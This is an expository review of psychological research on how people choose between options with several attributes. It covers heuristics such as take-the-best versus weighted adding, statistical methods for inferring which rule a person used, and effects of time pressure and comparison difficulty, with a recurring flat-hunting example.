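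In inference tasks, a cue's validity is the probability v that it is right, and the cue adds ln(v/(1 − v)) to the lead. A cue that is right 90 per cent of the time adds 2.2, and one that is right 64 per cent of the time adds about 0.6. In Lee and Cummins's experiment, the threshold model accounted for 84.5 per cent of decisions, more than either take-the-best or full weighing. It still did better than both after a penalty for its greater flexibility.

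Newell, Collins and Lee (2007), in *Adjusting the Spanner*, compare such a person to someone with an adjustable spanner rather than a box of tools. They taught 47 students to spot members of a secret society by six items of clothing, using 119 pairs on which take-the-best and full weighing agreed. They tested the students on pairs where the two disagreed, describing the clothes in words in one block and showing pictures in another. Twelve students followed take-the-best in at least 80 per cent of their choices and eight followed full weighing. Nine followed one rule for words and the other for pictures, and eighteen fitted none of these patterns.

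Take-the-best accounted for 53 per cent of the choices and full weighing for 46 per cent. A threshold model that gave each student either a low or a high threshold accounted for 70 per cent, and one that also let the threshold change between words and pictures accounted for 87 per cent. A theory in which students choose between two rules for each block would have fitted just as well, so these results don't show that people have one rule with a movable threshold. In every test pair, the most valid cue favoured one option and the rest together favoured the other. A threshold low enough to stop at the most valid cue therefore gives take-the-best's answer, and any higher threshold gives full weighing's answer.

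*The right tool for the job* (Newell and Lee, 2011) compared a threshold model with a rule-selection model in two experiments, and the threshold model performed better. Each person was consistent in how much evidence they considered, but the amount varied between people. However, the rule-selection model assumed that each person picked one of the two rules with some probability on every decision. This is much cruder than the theories of Payne and colleagues and of Rieskamp and Otto, in which conditions or experience determine the rule, so the model's poorer performance is only weak evidence against those theories.

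The facts a person looks up distinguish take-the-best from the threshold theory better than the person's choice does. Suppose two flats tie on the walk, and only one is quiet. Someone using take-the-best stops there. Someone with a threshold of 3.5 would have stopped if the flats had differed on the walk, but quiet gives a lead of only 3, so this person also checks the balconies. The threshold theory thus explains why so many participants in the experiments with purchasable facts kept buying after they had found a decisive cue. Both people choose the same flat here, so a learner without a record of the search could not tell them apart.

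### Facts that pull on one another

Parallel constraint satisfaction, the theory that Glöckner and Betsch use to explain very fast weighing, also has no threshold. Glöckner and Bröder (2011), in *Processing of recognition information and additional cues*, describe it as a network with a node for each option and each cue, in which links connect every cue to the options it supports or counts against. Activation enters through the cues, with more going to those the person considers more valid, and then flows back and forth between cues and options. The options also suppress each other. When the activations stop changing, the person chooses the option with the highest activation. The number of rounds of updating predicts the response time, and the final difference in activation between the options predicts the person's confidence.

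Activation also flows from options to cues, so an option that gets ahead strengthens the cues that favour it. If flat A got ahead, the walk would count for more as the decision went on, and the quiet street for less.

Glöckner and Bröder had people judge which of two cities was larger in 120 pairs. Participants could use their recognition of the cities' names and further cues that the experimenters provided. An analysis that combined choices, response times and confidence matched 77.5 per cent of people to the network, 15 per cent to take-the-best and at most 7.5 per cent to a rule that relies on recognition first. Even for the people matched to a priority rule, response times and confidence gave reason to doubt that they were going through the cues one by one.

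The 77.5 per cent is not the share of people who weigh as weighted adding prescribes, because Glöckner and Bröder used two versions of the network, and one squared the validities that people stated, which exaggerates the differences between cues. Squaring the flat-hunter's 4, 3 and 2 gives 16, 9 and 4, so the walk outweighs the quiet street and the balcony together by 16 to 13. A plain sum only roughly approximates the network, but it shows how someone could take every fact into account and still choose as take-the-best does.

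This process can stay the same under a deadline as long as the person can see all the facts. That fits Forst and Glöckner's finding that people told to decide quickly used much the same rules as people told to think carefully. When facts are hidden, a deadline prevents the person from seeing some of them, so those facts don't enter the network. The learner's main task is then to find out which facts the person saw.

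### The same flats on a free afternoon

Suppose the flat-hunter chose flat A in a hurry and is now choosing between the same two flats with plenty of time, all the facts on one page and the same weights of 4, 3 and 2.

| Theory | Why the person took A | First calm choice | Later calm choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and benefit | Weighing took too much effort | B, if a step is now cheap enough | The same |
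| Learning by reinforcement | Going by the walk had paid off | Usually A | Slowly more B, with feedback |
| Evidence accumulation | A lead of 4 was enough to stop | B, if the threshold is now above 4 | The same |
| Constraint satisfaction | Some facts about B were missing | B | The same |

Most of these theories allow an immediate switch to B, so a learner could not tell from such a switch which theory is right. That may not matter much for recommending flats, because B is the better flat by the person's own weights under all of them. The learner would need to know the reason only to predict the next hurried choice. By showing the person all the facts during that deadline, the learner could find out whether the person had merely missed some of them.

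A person who stays with A is harder to interpret. Under Lieder and Griffiths's theory, someone with a free afternoon might still decide that two flats are not worth weighing. Raising the stakes should change that person's choice, though it might also raise an accumulator's threshold. Someone acting out of habit would need practice on conflict pairs to change, with feedback about what each choice was worth, and Bröder and Schiffer's results suggest that 80 rounds may be too few. Someone whose network exaggerates the top attribute would take A each time but should hesitate, because the quiet street and the balcony still favour the other flat. For someone with weights of 6, 3 and 2, A is the better flat, so they would take it on every free afternoon, whatever the stakes and however much feedback they received.

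## Statistical models that estimate which rule was used

Someone who takes flat A on some days and flat B on others may be switching rules, making mistakes or both. With enough choices, an analyst can estimate how much of each occurs by fitting a mixture model, which assumes that every choice comes from one of a short list of rules and estimates how often the person uses each rule.

### From a choice to a probability for each rule

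The analyst first works out what each rule prescribes. For flats A and B, with weights of 4, 3 and 2, take-the-best prescribes A and weighted adding prescribes B. The analyst then allows for execution errors. If the person picks at random 20 per cent of the time, they take A with probability 0.9 when using take-the-best and 0.1 when using weighted adding. Finally, each rule gets a share, which is the probability that the person uses it for a given choice. The likelihood of a choice is a weighted sum over the rules:

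P(choice) = share of take-the-best × P(choice under take-the-best) + share of weighted adding × P(choice under weighted adding).

If the share of take-the-best is 30 per cent, the person chooses A with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34.

Bayes' theorem uses this sum to give the probability that a particular choice came from take-the-best. Take-the-best contributes 0.27 of the 0.34, so if the person chooses A, that probability is 0.27/0.34, or 79 per cent.

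| Observed choice | Contribution of take-the-best | Contribution of weighted adding | Probability that it came from take-the-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.27 | 0.07 | 79% |
| B over A | 0.03 | 0.63 | 5% |
| In any other pair, the flat both rules favour | 0.27 | 0.63 | 30% |

Choices from the other twenty-seven pairs leave the probability at its initial 30 per cent, but the analyst can use them to estimate the error rate. If, in 90 per cent of these choices, the person takes the flat that both rules favour, they must be picking at random 20 per cent of the time. If e is that 20 per cent and P is the proportion of choices between A and B that go to A, the share of take-the-best is (P − e/2)/(1 − e) = (0.34 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.3.

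This calculation assumes that errors are equally common on every pair, as Scheibehenne and colleagues do in their version of the model. Suppose a person always adds, and guesses on 40 per cent of choices between A and B, where the sums are close, and on 10 per cent of the others. Between A and B, this person takes A 20 per cent of the time. When both rules favour the same flat, the person takes it 95 per cent of the time. The analyst would calculate a share of (0.2 − 0.05)/0.9, or 17 per cent, for a rule the person never uses.

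### Mixing rules and having only one

An analyst can also assume that each person uses a single rule and estimate which one it is. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of all the person's choices under each rule, then adds the products, weighting each by the probability of its rule. For a person who mixes rules, the analyst instead computes the weighted sum for each choice first and then multiplies the sums.

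The two assumptions can lead to different conclusions. Suppose take-the-best favours A and weighted adding favours B, and someone choosing between them ten times takes A six times and picks at random 20 per cent of the time. The probability of this sequence is 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴ = 0.000053 under take-the-best and 0.1⁶ × 0.9⁴ = 0.00000066 under weighted adding. An analyst who assumes one rule per person, and considers both equally likely beforehand, would put the odds at 81 to 1 for take-the-best. But if the person uses take-the-best for 62.5 per cent of choices and weighted adding for the rest, the probability of the sequence is 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴ = 0.0012, more than twenty times higher than under take-the-best alone.

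In Pachur's first experiment, 18 of 40 people were classified as using take-the-best. Such counts assign each person the one rule that describes them best, and don't measure how often the person used it.

### When a second rule is worth adding

Adding rules to a model never worsens its best fit to a person's choices, so an analyst could explain anything by adding enough of them. Scheibehenne and colleagues call this problem "strategy sprawl". They address it with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the choices are under one model than under another. The calculation averages over every possible value of the unknown shares and error rates, so a flexible model is penalised for giving probability to choices that the person did not make.

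For example, suppose someone follows take-the-best without error on forty conflict pairs. A model with only take-the-best and no errors gives these choices a probability of 1. A mixture in which every share s from 0 to 1 is equally likely gives them the average of s⁴⁰, which is 1/41. The odds are therefore 41 to 1 for the single rule, even though the mixture could also match the choices perfectly at s = 1.

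Scheibehenne and colleagues simulated people who followed known rules and checked whether the Bayes factor identified those rules. They chose the pairs of options so that one rule's answer did not predict the other's, which means the rules disagreed on about half of the pairs.

| How the simulated person chose | Random picks | Number of choices | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule throughout | None | 80 | 40 to 1 for one rule |
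| One rule for 80% of choices, the other for 20% | None | 80 | 19 to 1 for a mixture |
| One rule throughout | 50% | 80 | 4 to 1 for one rule |
| Each rule for half the choices | 50% | 80 | 8 to 1 for a mixture |
| Each rule for half the choices | 50% | 160 | 84 to 1 for a mixture |

When half the choices were random, the evidence was much weaker, and doubling the number of choices made up for only part of the loss. Without errors, the odds for an even mixture had exceeded a million to one. With 80 choices, the odds for a single rule could never exceed 40 to 1, but the odds for a mixture could go far higher. A preference learner can thus get very strong evidence that someone mixes rules, but it needs a long record of choices to get equally strong evidence that someone does not. The odds also compare only the models tested. Scheibehenne and colleagues point out that the best of them may still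 describe the person very badly, so they also check how well each fitted model reproduces the choices.

Scheibehenne and colleagues then applied the method to the experiment in which Rieskamp and Otto rewarded one group for take-the-best and another for weighing. They analysed only the last 48 of each person's 168 choices, because behaviour had mostly settled by then. In the group rewarded for take-the-best, a mixture fitted better than take-the-best alone for 16 of 20 people, and better than weighing alone for 19. In the other group, weighing alone was enough for 14 of 20. Some of this evidence is weak, because they counted any odds above even as favouring a model, and the odds for a single rule could not exceed 25 to 1 here.

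After 120 rounds of rewards for take-the-best, most people still did not use it exclusively, perhaps because they found weighing easier to apply or preferred it from the start. This is encouraging for a preference learner, because even occasional weighing reveals how a person trades one attribute against another.

### A change of rule or an error

*A shift in strategy or "error"?* (Davis-Stober and Brown, 2011) compares three explanations of why a person's choices vary. The person might follow one rule and depart from it at most 3 per cent of the time, follow one rule and depart from it up to 20 per cent of the time, or switch between rules without error.

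They illustrated the problem by applying take-the-best, tallying and weighted adding to two pairs of options. In the first pair, as with flats A and B, one option had the most important attribute and the other had the next two. Take-the-best favoured the option with the most important attribute, while tallying and weighted adding favoured the other. In the second pair, one option had the two most important attributes, and the other had the second most important and the two least important. Take-the-best and weighted adding favoured the option with the most important attribute, and only tallying favoured the other.

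Take-the-best and tallying disagreed on both pairs, so neither pair could reveal the error rate. One simulated person made 51 of 60 choices as take-the-best prescribes. That person might have used take-the-best with errors on 15 per cent of choices, or switched to tallying for 15 per cent of them, and the data are equally likely either way. In three of the 25 simulated data sets, models tied in this way on a standard score that penalises adjustable parameters.

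Davis-Stober and Brown broke the ties with a score called normalized maximum likelihood, which divides how well a model can fit the actual choices by the sum of how well it could have fitted every possible set of choices. Take-the-best with up to 20 per cent errors fitted the person's choices no better than a mixture of take-the-best and tallying. It scored better only because it is simpler, meaning that it can fit fewer possible sets of choices.

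Some behaviour is impossible under any mixture of the three rules. In the first pair, only take-the-best chooses the option that is better on the top attribute, and it does the same in the second pair, so no mixture can make that choice more likely in the first pair than in the second. One simulated person chose the option better on that attribute 28 times out of 30 in the first pair and once out of 30 in the second. A two-rule mixture still received the best score, because the method only ranks the models on its list and one of them must come first.

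Davis-Stober and Brown also reanalysed the data from Tversky's experiment on circular preferences. They considered one rule that produces circular preferences and two that do not. The circular rule, with a fairly high error rate, best described two of the eight students, and a mixture of the other two rules best described the remaining six. They therefore concluded that the evidence for circular preferences was relatively weak.

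Their example of a mixture is a diner who orders the cheapest dish on some days and chooses by the quality of the food on others. As with the two flat-hunters who made identical choices, the model cannot show whether this diner is switching between shortcuts or cares more about money on some days than on others.

### Rules that change over time

An ordinary mixture model ignores the order of choices. It treats a flat-hunter who chooses A five times and then B five times the same as one who alternates between them, even though the first record suggests a single change of rule, perhaps because a deadline passed.

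Lee, Gluck and Walsh (2019) built models that look for switches between rules. According to *Strategy Inference and Switch Detection Method Generalizes to Category Learning*, by Hough, Gluck and Lee, these models allow a person to switch rules at any point in an experiment and use data on how people processed the information as well as what they chose. Hough and colleagues found that the approach also worked in an experiment where people learned to sort faces into categories.

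The models use a "spike-and-slab" prior, which assigns some probability to the person never switching (the spike) and spreads the rest over the possible switch points (the slab). The analyst therefore infers a switch only if the choices are good evidence for one. Suppose the flat-hunter takes A five times and then B five times, and picks at random 20 per cent of the time. The analyst gives a probability of one half to no switch and divides the other half equally among the nine possible switch points, with either rule equally likely to come first. Using one rule throughout would require five errors, so the odds are about 4,000 to 1 in favour of a switch. The probability that it came immediately after the fifth choice is 80 per cent, rising to 98 per cent if the range is widened by one choice either side.

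Lee and Gluck (2021) extended the method in *Modeling Strategy Switches in Multi-attribute Decision Making*. Their version estimates how prone each person and the group as a whole are to switching, how often people use each rule, and which rule they tend to switch to from each of the others. They demonstrated it on data from five earlier experiments, including one in which 38 people made 120 choices each and the 2018 experiment on quick choices between job candidates. Lee's published code for the method, *Switching Strategies*, allows at most five switches per person. Its standard list of strategies is take-the-best, tallying, weighted adding and guessing, but two of the experiments needed their own lists.

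Mistry and Trueblood (2015), in *Reconstructing the Bayesian Adaptive Toolbox*, estimated the probability that a student was using each rule on each trial. They had 34 students choose among three stocks 120 times. Each stock had four yes/no attributes, and each fact a student bought cost 5 per cent of the reward for that trial. The rewards favoured weighing in some blocks of 30 trials and take-the-best in others. The students knew that the environment might change between blocks, but not how.

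On average, the students bought only 31 per cent of the facts. On about 90 per cent of trials, they did not buy enough to carry out any standard rule in full. Mistry and Trueblood therefore redefined the rules so that each one works with whatever facts the person has bought and makes some patterns of buying more likely than others. The probability that a person used a given rule is then proportional to

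prior probability of the rule × P(facts bought under the rule) × P(choice given those facts and the rule).

Suppose the flat-hunter looks up only the walk for both flats and takes A. Assume that people look up nothing else on 80 per cent of occasions when using take-the-best and on 5 per cent when weighing. If the share of take-the-best is 30 per cent, the probability that the flat-hunter used it is 0.3 × 0.8 divided by (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05), or 87 per cent. The choice of A does not change this probability, because someone who weighs but knows only about the walk would also take A.

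With the standard definitions, the model attributed 85 per cent of the students' choices to weighing and almost none to a priority rule. With the new definitions, it attributed 55 per cent of the same choices to weighing and 35 per cent to a priority rule. The new definitions also raised the model's accuracy from 72 to 77 per cent, and allowing for students learning which rule worked better raised it to between 80 and 82 per cent. However, the split between the rules depends on which buying patterns count as signs of weighing, which Mistry and Trueblood decided with a scoring scheme they describe as illustrative.

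The trial-by-trial estimates also revealed habits that an average over the whole experiment would have hidden. When students began with two blocks that favoured weighing, their use of the rules became unstable at the start of the first block that favoured take-the-best, but they returned to weighing before that block ended.

### Shoppers and difficult choices

Consumer researchers usually do not know how much each attribute matters to a shopper, so they have to estimate the weights as well as the rule. In *The Influence of Task Complexity on Consumer Choice*, Swait and Adamowicz (2001) developed a model that uses the difficulty of a choice to help predict how people make it. They give the details in their earlier working paper, *Choice Task Complexity and Decision Strategy Selection* (1997).

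They asked 280 grocery shoppers to make up to 16 choices each among frozen orange juices that differed in brand, grade, sweetness, package size and price. They measured the difficulty of each choice by its entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is a rough estimate of the chance that a shopper picks each option, giving every attribute the same weight. Entropy is 0 when one option is certain to be chosen and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 when three options are equally likely to be chosen. They represented fatigue by the total entropy of the choices a shopper had already made.

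In the model, a shopper is in one of several hidden states at each choice. Each state has its own weights in an ordinary logit model, and the probability of being in each state depends on difficulty and fatigue. The best-fitting version had three states. In one, which Swait and Adamowicz call compensatory, many attributes mattered. In another, shoppers chose mainly by brand and sweetness. In the third, they relied on a few details, such as the price of the generic juice and the package size of one brand.

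According to Swait and Adamowicz, shoppers tended to start in the compensatory state and move towards the brand-and-sweetness state as they tired. But the equation and coefficients in the working paper imply that fatigue at first pushes shoppers in the opposite direction. So the evidence that the weights changed with the task is stronger than the evidence for the direction of the change.

It is also unclear whether the states are rules. The 2001 paper describes its framework as compensatory, meaning that shoppers always add up weighted attributes and a simpler rule appears only as some weights close to zero. But some sweetness weights also changed sign between states. In the brand-and-sweetness state, shoppers disliked sweetened juice from every brand (the weight for the generic one was −6.6). In the compensatory state, sweetness counted in favour of the generic juice (+0.9) and one other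 brand. A shortcut could lead shoppers to ignore sweetness or rely on it more heavily, but it would not turn a liking into a dislike, so the states probably reflect differences in taste as well as in how people chose.

### Screening one option at a time

People facing a long list of hotels often quickly reject the unsuitable ones before comparing the rest. In 2026, Cooper and Hawkins published a mixture model that uses choices and response times to infer how each person does this screening. The model groups rules by whether a person considers every attribute and whether a good attribute can make up for a bad one, and estimates which group best explains each person's decisions.

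In an early version, which they presented in the talk *Discriminating between models of processing in multi-attribute choice* (2022), evidence about each attribute builds up separately until it is strong enough to count for or against the hotel. Suppose someone needs 0.5 seconds to judge the price and 0.8 seconds to judge the rating, and rejects any hotel that fails on either. This person can reject a hotel that fails on both after 0.5 seconds, but needs 0.8 seconds to accept one that passes on both, because accepting it requires waiting for the slower judgment. Someone who always considers both attributes before deciding would need at least 0.8 seconds in either case. Researchers can therefore use response times to distinguish people who make identical choices.

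To test the model, Cooper and Hawkins (2026) told people how to combine the price and rating of each hotel. They report that the model identified the expected way of processing for every participant. This is a stronger test than fitting the model to choices when nobody knows how people made them. But it doesn't show how the model would perform with people who invent their own ways of screening, or who change them partway through the list.

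### Beyond the usual rules

Most of these models select from rules that psychologists proposed decades ago. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system that looks for new ones. Agents based on a large language model write competing theories as short programs and design an experiment for which the theories predict different choices. The system then recruits people online, compares their choices with the predictions, and has an agent revise or replace the weaker theory before starting again.

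In one run, AutoCog began with take-the-best and weighted adding. People chose between two products that several experts had each rated 0 or 1, and the screen showed how reliable each expert was. After ten experiments with 250 people in total, AutoCog had produced two theories. One was a mixture in which people use take-the-best on some trials and a flexible kind of weighing on others. In the other, people always add the weighted ratings, and each weight is the expert's reliability raised to some power. A power of 0 gives tallying, 1 gives weighted adding, and a large power gives take-the-best.

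If the flat-hunter's importance weights worked this way, flat A would score 4 to the power k and flat B would score 3 to the power k plus 2 to the power k. B wins when k is 1, and A wins once k exceeds about 1.5. One version of Glöckner and Bröder's network squares the weights, so k is 2 and A wins. A deadline that raised k from 1 to 2 would produce the same choices as a change from weighing to take-the-best, much like the movable threshold in theories with only one procedure.

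The theory with the adjustable power predicted choices much better than the mixture, with an average squared error of 0.010 compared with 0.048. It also did better than take-the-best, tallying and weighted adding on data from an older experiment. But these are errors in predicting the proportion of people who chose each option. A group can produce similar proportions whether its members each have a fixed power or all switch rules, so this result is only weak evidence against switching within a person.

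In a second run, the experts could give ratings above 1, and AutoCog found that people responded less and less to each additional point. Jagadish and colleagues tested this in a new preregistered experiment. People chose between an option that led 1 to 0 on one expert's rating and an option that led 5 to 4 on another's, and they chose the first 58 per cent of the time. Take-the-best, tallying and ordinary weighted adding don't predict this. In a related test, raising all the ratings by the same amount weakened people's preferences by only about 3 percentage points, and the statistical support was correspondingly weaker.

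AutoCog is also influenced by the usual rules. When Jagadish and colleagues simulated people who followed unusual rules, it often found the rule within five rounds. But it needed twenty rounds to find theories that matched the behaviour of simulated people who used only one cue or went against most of the cues. When people using the standard rules made very noisy choices, its theories drifted towards random guessing.

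A rule missing from the list can also be mistaken for one on it. In most of Atun and colleagues' simulations, for example, the rule that picks a single attribute at random looked like weighing.

### When nobody supplies the weights

AutoCog could estimate the power because the experts' reliabilities were shown on screen. For choices between flats, a learner would have to estimate both the weights and the power from the same choices. Weights of 4, 3 and 2 with a power of 2 give the same sums as weights of 16, 9 and 4 with a power of 1, so the learner could not tell whether the person exaggerates the importance of a short walk when choosing or simply cares about it that much.

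Most of the other models also rely on weights that the experimenter supplied. For the experiment with 38 people, for instance, Lee's code calculates the weighted-adding choice by giving the four cues weights of 1.39, 1.10, 0.85 and 0.80 for everyone. If a participant instead gave the first cue a weight of 3, it would outweigh the other three together, and the participant would always choose the option it favored when it separated the two. The model would probably classify this person as a take-the-best user on those pairs, even if they were weighing and adding all the cues.

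The same mistake can affect the estimated share of each rule. Suppose a flat-hunter has weights of 6, 3 and 2 and always uses weighted adding, except for the 20 per cent of choices made at random. This person takes A over B 90 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumes weights of 4, 3 and 2 would calculate the share of take-the-best as (0.9 − 0.1)/0.8, or 100 per cent. With the correct weights, take-the-best and weighted adding agree on all twenty-eight pairs, so the analyst could not estimate either rule's share from any number of choices.

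Estimating the weights is also problematic. *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much* (Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues, 2013) examined a popular model for finding people who ignore an attribute. The model assigns each person to a class, and some classes fix the attribute's weight at zero. Earlier studies had used such models to estimate that 61 per cent or even 90 per cent of people ignored cost.

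Hess and colleagues argue that these classes also include people who care about the attribute a little. In a logit model, someone with a weight of 0.2 on a balcony takes the flat that has one about 55 per cent of the time when the flats are otherwise equal. Over sixteen such choices, this person would take a flat with a balcony about nine times, compared with about eight for someone who doesn't care about balconies at all. If the only alternative is a class with a much larger weight, the model will tend to put this person in the class with a weight of zero.

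They tested this on three data sets by letting the model estimate the lower weight instead of fixing it at zero. The model then fitted better, and for most attributes the lower weight was not zero. In another version, they kept the class with zero weight but let the weights in the other class vary from person to person. The estimated number of people ignoring an attribute fell substantially, in some cases to none. They acknowledge that a class with a low estimated weight may still include some people who really are ignoring the attribute.

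The difference matters a great deal when the attribute is cost. Economists calculate how much someone would pay for an improvement by dividing its weight by the weight on cost. If the cost weight is zero, the result is infinite, so a learner that estimated a small cost weight as zero would predict that the person would pay any price for a balcony.

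## Studies that test changed values against changed rules and added error

People in a hurry sometimes take more risks than people with time to think. They may like risk more when hurried, make more mistakes, or use a simpler rule, and all three can change choices in the same way. Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021), in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, tested these explanations against one another in a single model. Their task has no right answer, so it allows for a real change in what people want, unlike the experiments with insects and diamonds.

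### One model with room for all three explanations

Participants repeatedly chose between two gambles, and the experimenters paid out one of their choices. In the first study, 43 people saw the same 120 pairs twice, once with 30 seconds per choice and once with 2 seconds. In the second, 60 people chose between gambles with up to four outcomes. They had 30 seconds for some choices and a shorter personal limit for the others. That limit averaged about 4 seconds, and each person had made only a quarter of their practice choices within it.

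The model includes a weighing rule that gives each gamble x the value

U(x) = EV(x) + β × SD(x).

EV is the average of the gamble's payoffs, and SD is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they vary. β is the person's attitude to risk and is negative for someone who dislikes risk. For example, an even chance of 10 or nothing has an EV of 5 and an SD of 5. Someone with a β of −0.39, the average in the first study, values it at 5 − 0.39 × 5 = 3.05, so they prefer a sure 4. Someone with a β of −0.1 values it at 4.5, so they prefer the gamble.

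People do not always take the option they value more. The model gives the probability of choosing y over x as

P(y) = Φ((U(y) − U(x))/θ).

The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns a difference of zero into 50 per cent and a large difference into nearly 0 or 100 per cent. The larger θ is, the more often the person errs.

The model also allows for a person not weighing at all. It includes three priority rules that, like the one Tversky studied, ignore small differences. One rule starts with the most likely outcome of each gamble, another with the highest and the third with the lowest. The model is hierarchical: it estimates the group's tendencies together with each person's, so a few odd choices have less effect on any individual estimate.

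| | Study 1, 30 s | Study 1, 2 s | Study 2, 30 s | Study 2, about 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of choices for the riskier gamble | 36% | 40% | 34% | 38% |
| Error (θ) | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Probability that a person used a priority rule | 4% | 23% | 21% | 38% |

Error clearly increased under time pressure in both studies. If someone valued one option enough to choose it 75 per cent of the time when unhurried, they would choose it only 62 per cent of the time when hurried in the first study and 69 per cent in the second. People under time pressure also more often chose a gamble that was worse than the alternative whatever their attitude to risk. In the second study, when the worse gamble in such a pair was the riskier one, people chose it 3.3 per cent of the time without time pressure and 9.7 per cent with it.

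Estimated attitudes to risk, measured by β, barely differed between conditions. The difference was 0.02 in the first study and 0.04 in the second, where the average β was −0.57. The first study's 95 per cent interval includes differences of up to 0.18, nearly half of the average dislike of risk in that study. The second study's interval only goes up to 0.12, so it is better evidence that people's values stayed much the same.

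The evidence for a change of rule is mixed. The increase in priority rules was statistically credible in the first study but narrowly missed that standard in the second. The increase also cannot explain the extra risk-taking, because most people who used a priority rule considered the lowest outcome first, which usually favours the safer gamble.

The model also assumes that each person uses one rule throughout a condition. Someone who weighed most gambles under time pressure but judged the rest by their lowest outcome could therefore look like someone who weighed them all carelessly. Some of the increase in θ may come from switching between rules, a possibility that Olschewski and Rieskamp leave to future research.

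### A test that needs no model

Random mistakes have a limit that anyone can check by counting choices. Suppose someone would take an option with probability s but picks at random on a proportion e of occasions. They then take it with probability

(1 − e)s + e/2.

This share always lies between s and one half, so random picks can raise an unpopular option's share towards 50 per cent but cannot make it the majority choice. If people picked at random on an extra 29 per cent of hurried choices, the riskier gamble's share would rise from 36 to 40 per cent, as it did in the first study. Random errors alone therefore could not explain why the flat-hunter chose flat A 10 per cent of the time when calm and 70 per cent of the time in a hurry.

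A slightly greater taste for risk could also raise the share from 36 to 40 per cent, so a share that stays below 50 per cent does not prove that error is responsible. But a greater taste for risk should raise the riskier gamble's share whether its average payoff is good or poor. In both studies, hurried people took the riskier gamble more often when its average payoff was poor and less often when it was very good, as they would if they were making more mistakes.

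The test is strictly valid only when one person chooses repeatedly from the same pair. Suppose 60 people always prefer flat A and 40 always prefer flat B. If a deadline makes the 60 who prefer A guess but does not affect the others, A's share falls from 60 to 30 per cent, although nobody's values or rules have changed. An average over several pairs can cross 50 per cent in the same way if errors increase more on some pairs than on others.

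### Errors that can produce a majority

Even one person choosing from one pair can cross 50 per cent if the errors affect only the less important attributes. Suppose the flat-hunter always notices the walk to work but overlooks the quiet street with probability m and the balcony, independently, with the same probability. The weights are still 4, 3 and 2, and the person still adds up whatever they notice. They take B only if they notice both of its advantages, so they take A with probability

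1 − (1 − m)².

They take A about 10 per cent of the time when m is 5 per cent and about 70 per cent of the time when m is 45 per cent. A becomes the majority choice once m passes 29 per cent. A higher rate of overlooked facts can therefore produce the flat-hunter's entire reversal.

This happens because overlooking a fact about B can only make B look worse. If the person instead overestimated and underestimated the value of quiet equally often and by similar amounts, the mistakes would balance out and B would stay ahead.

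A different pair of flats can distinguish overlooking facts from using take-the-best. Suppose two flats are equally far from work, and one's only advantage is a quiet street while the other's is a balcony. Without other errors, someone who uses take-the-best always picks the quiet one, as does someone who weighs every fact. Someone who overlooks each fact 45 per cent of the time, and guesses after overlooking both, picks it only 65 per cent of the time.

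### Forced waits and missed deadlines

Some apparent effects of hurry come from the comparison group. *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments with about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. Participants chose between a sure amount and an even chance of a larger amount or nothing. Some had at most 7 seconds to answer, while others had to wait 7 or 20 seconds before answering.

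When the amounts were losses, people gambled 45.6 per cent of the time if they had to wait and 53.3 per cent if they were hurried. In the American experiment, the share rose from 54 to 63 per cent. Random picks that are equally common for every person and choice would move the share toward 50 per cent but not past it, so they cannot explain either increase. They could explain the fall from 67.3 to 60.8 per cent when the amounts were gains.

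The last experiment, with 606 people, also had a group with no time rule. This group gambled on losses 45.4 per cent of the time, almost the same as the hurried group's 45.3 per cent, while people who had to wait did so only 39.5 per cent of the time. Waiting, rather than hurry, had changed the choices in this experiment, so an observer cannot assume that the slowest choices show someone's usual values.

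Deadlines can also change who is in the data. Kocher, Schindler and colleagues (2018), in *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects*, had 379 people make 24 choices with a tight time limit and 24 with ample time. Ninety people missed a tight deadline. Even with ample time, these people chose differently from the others, took longer and earned more on average.

In half of the problems, one gamble could only lose money, while the other offered a possible win but was worse on average. With ample time, the whole group took the gamble with the possible win in 57.4 per cent of choices. Under time pressure, the people who met the deadlines took it in 60.8 per cent. A researcher who put different people in the two conditions and discarded those who were late would find an increase of 3.4 percentage points. Nearly all of that increase would come from dropping people, because those who met the deadlines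 had already taken this gamble in 60.7 per cent of choices with ample time. Those who missed the deadlines took it in 47.0 per cent of choices with ample time and 48.0 per cent under pressure.

This is unlikely to explain the results on losses in the four experiments, because hurried participants left only 2.5 to 4.4 per cent of those questions unanswered.

### When options are hard to compare

Error also depends on what people are comparing. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose that a comparison is harder when it involves larger trade-offs. They measure ease by dividing the difference in total value by the sum of the absolute differences on each attribute. For flats A and B, this ratio is (5 − 4)/(4 + 3 + 2) = 1/9. It would be 1 if one flat were at least as good as the other on every attribute.

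Of the twenty-eight pairs of flats, A and B have the lowest score, so a weigher should make the most mistakes when choosing between them. They are also the only pair that distinguishes take-the-best from weighted adding. With the settings from Shubatt and Yang's simulations, the flat-hunter would take B only 53 per cent of the time.

Researchers tested the measure with 662 choices between phone plans, where one plan always saved a fictional customer more money. When people saw the same choice again, they chose a different plan about 5 per cent of the time if there was almost no trade-off, and more than four times as often if the choice had the lowest score on the measure. Similar measures predicted inconsistency in choices between gambles and between payments at different dates.

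In Shubatt and Yang's model, the better of two options is always chosen more than half the time, so this kind of error passes the 50 per cent test. Adding a third option can change that. Suppose the flat-hunter's values favour B, but they find A and B almost impossible to compare. They can easily see that A is better than a third flat, which has the same short walk as A but a leaking roof. Because they have learned that A is better than something, and have learned much less about B, they may choose A more than half the time.

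Asking people for prices can also make stable values look unstable. One gamble offers a 19 per cent chance of $23.50, and another a 94 per cent chance of $4.75. Both are worth about $4.47 on average. People tend to choose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, as if they cared more about the size of the prize when naming a price. Shubatt and Yang explain this without assuming that values change. In their account, the riskier gamble is harder to compare with a sure sum than the safer one is, so people price it towards the middle of the range from nothing to $23.50, which is too high.

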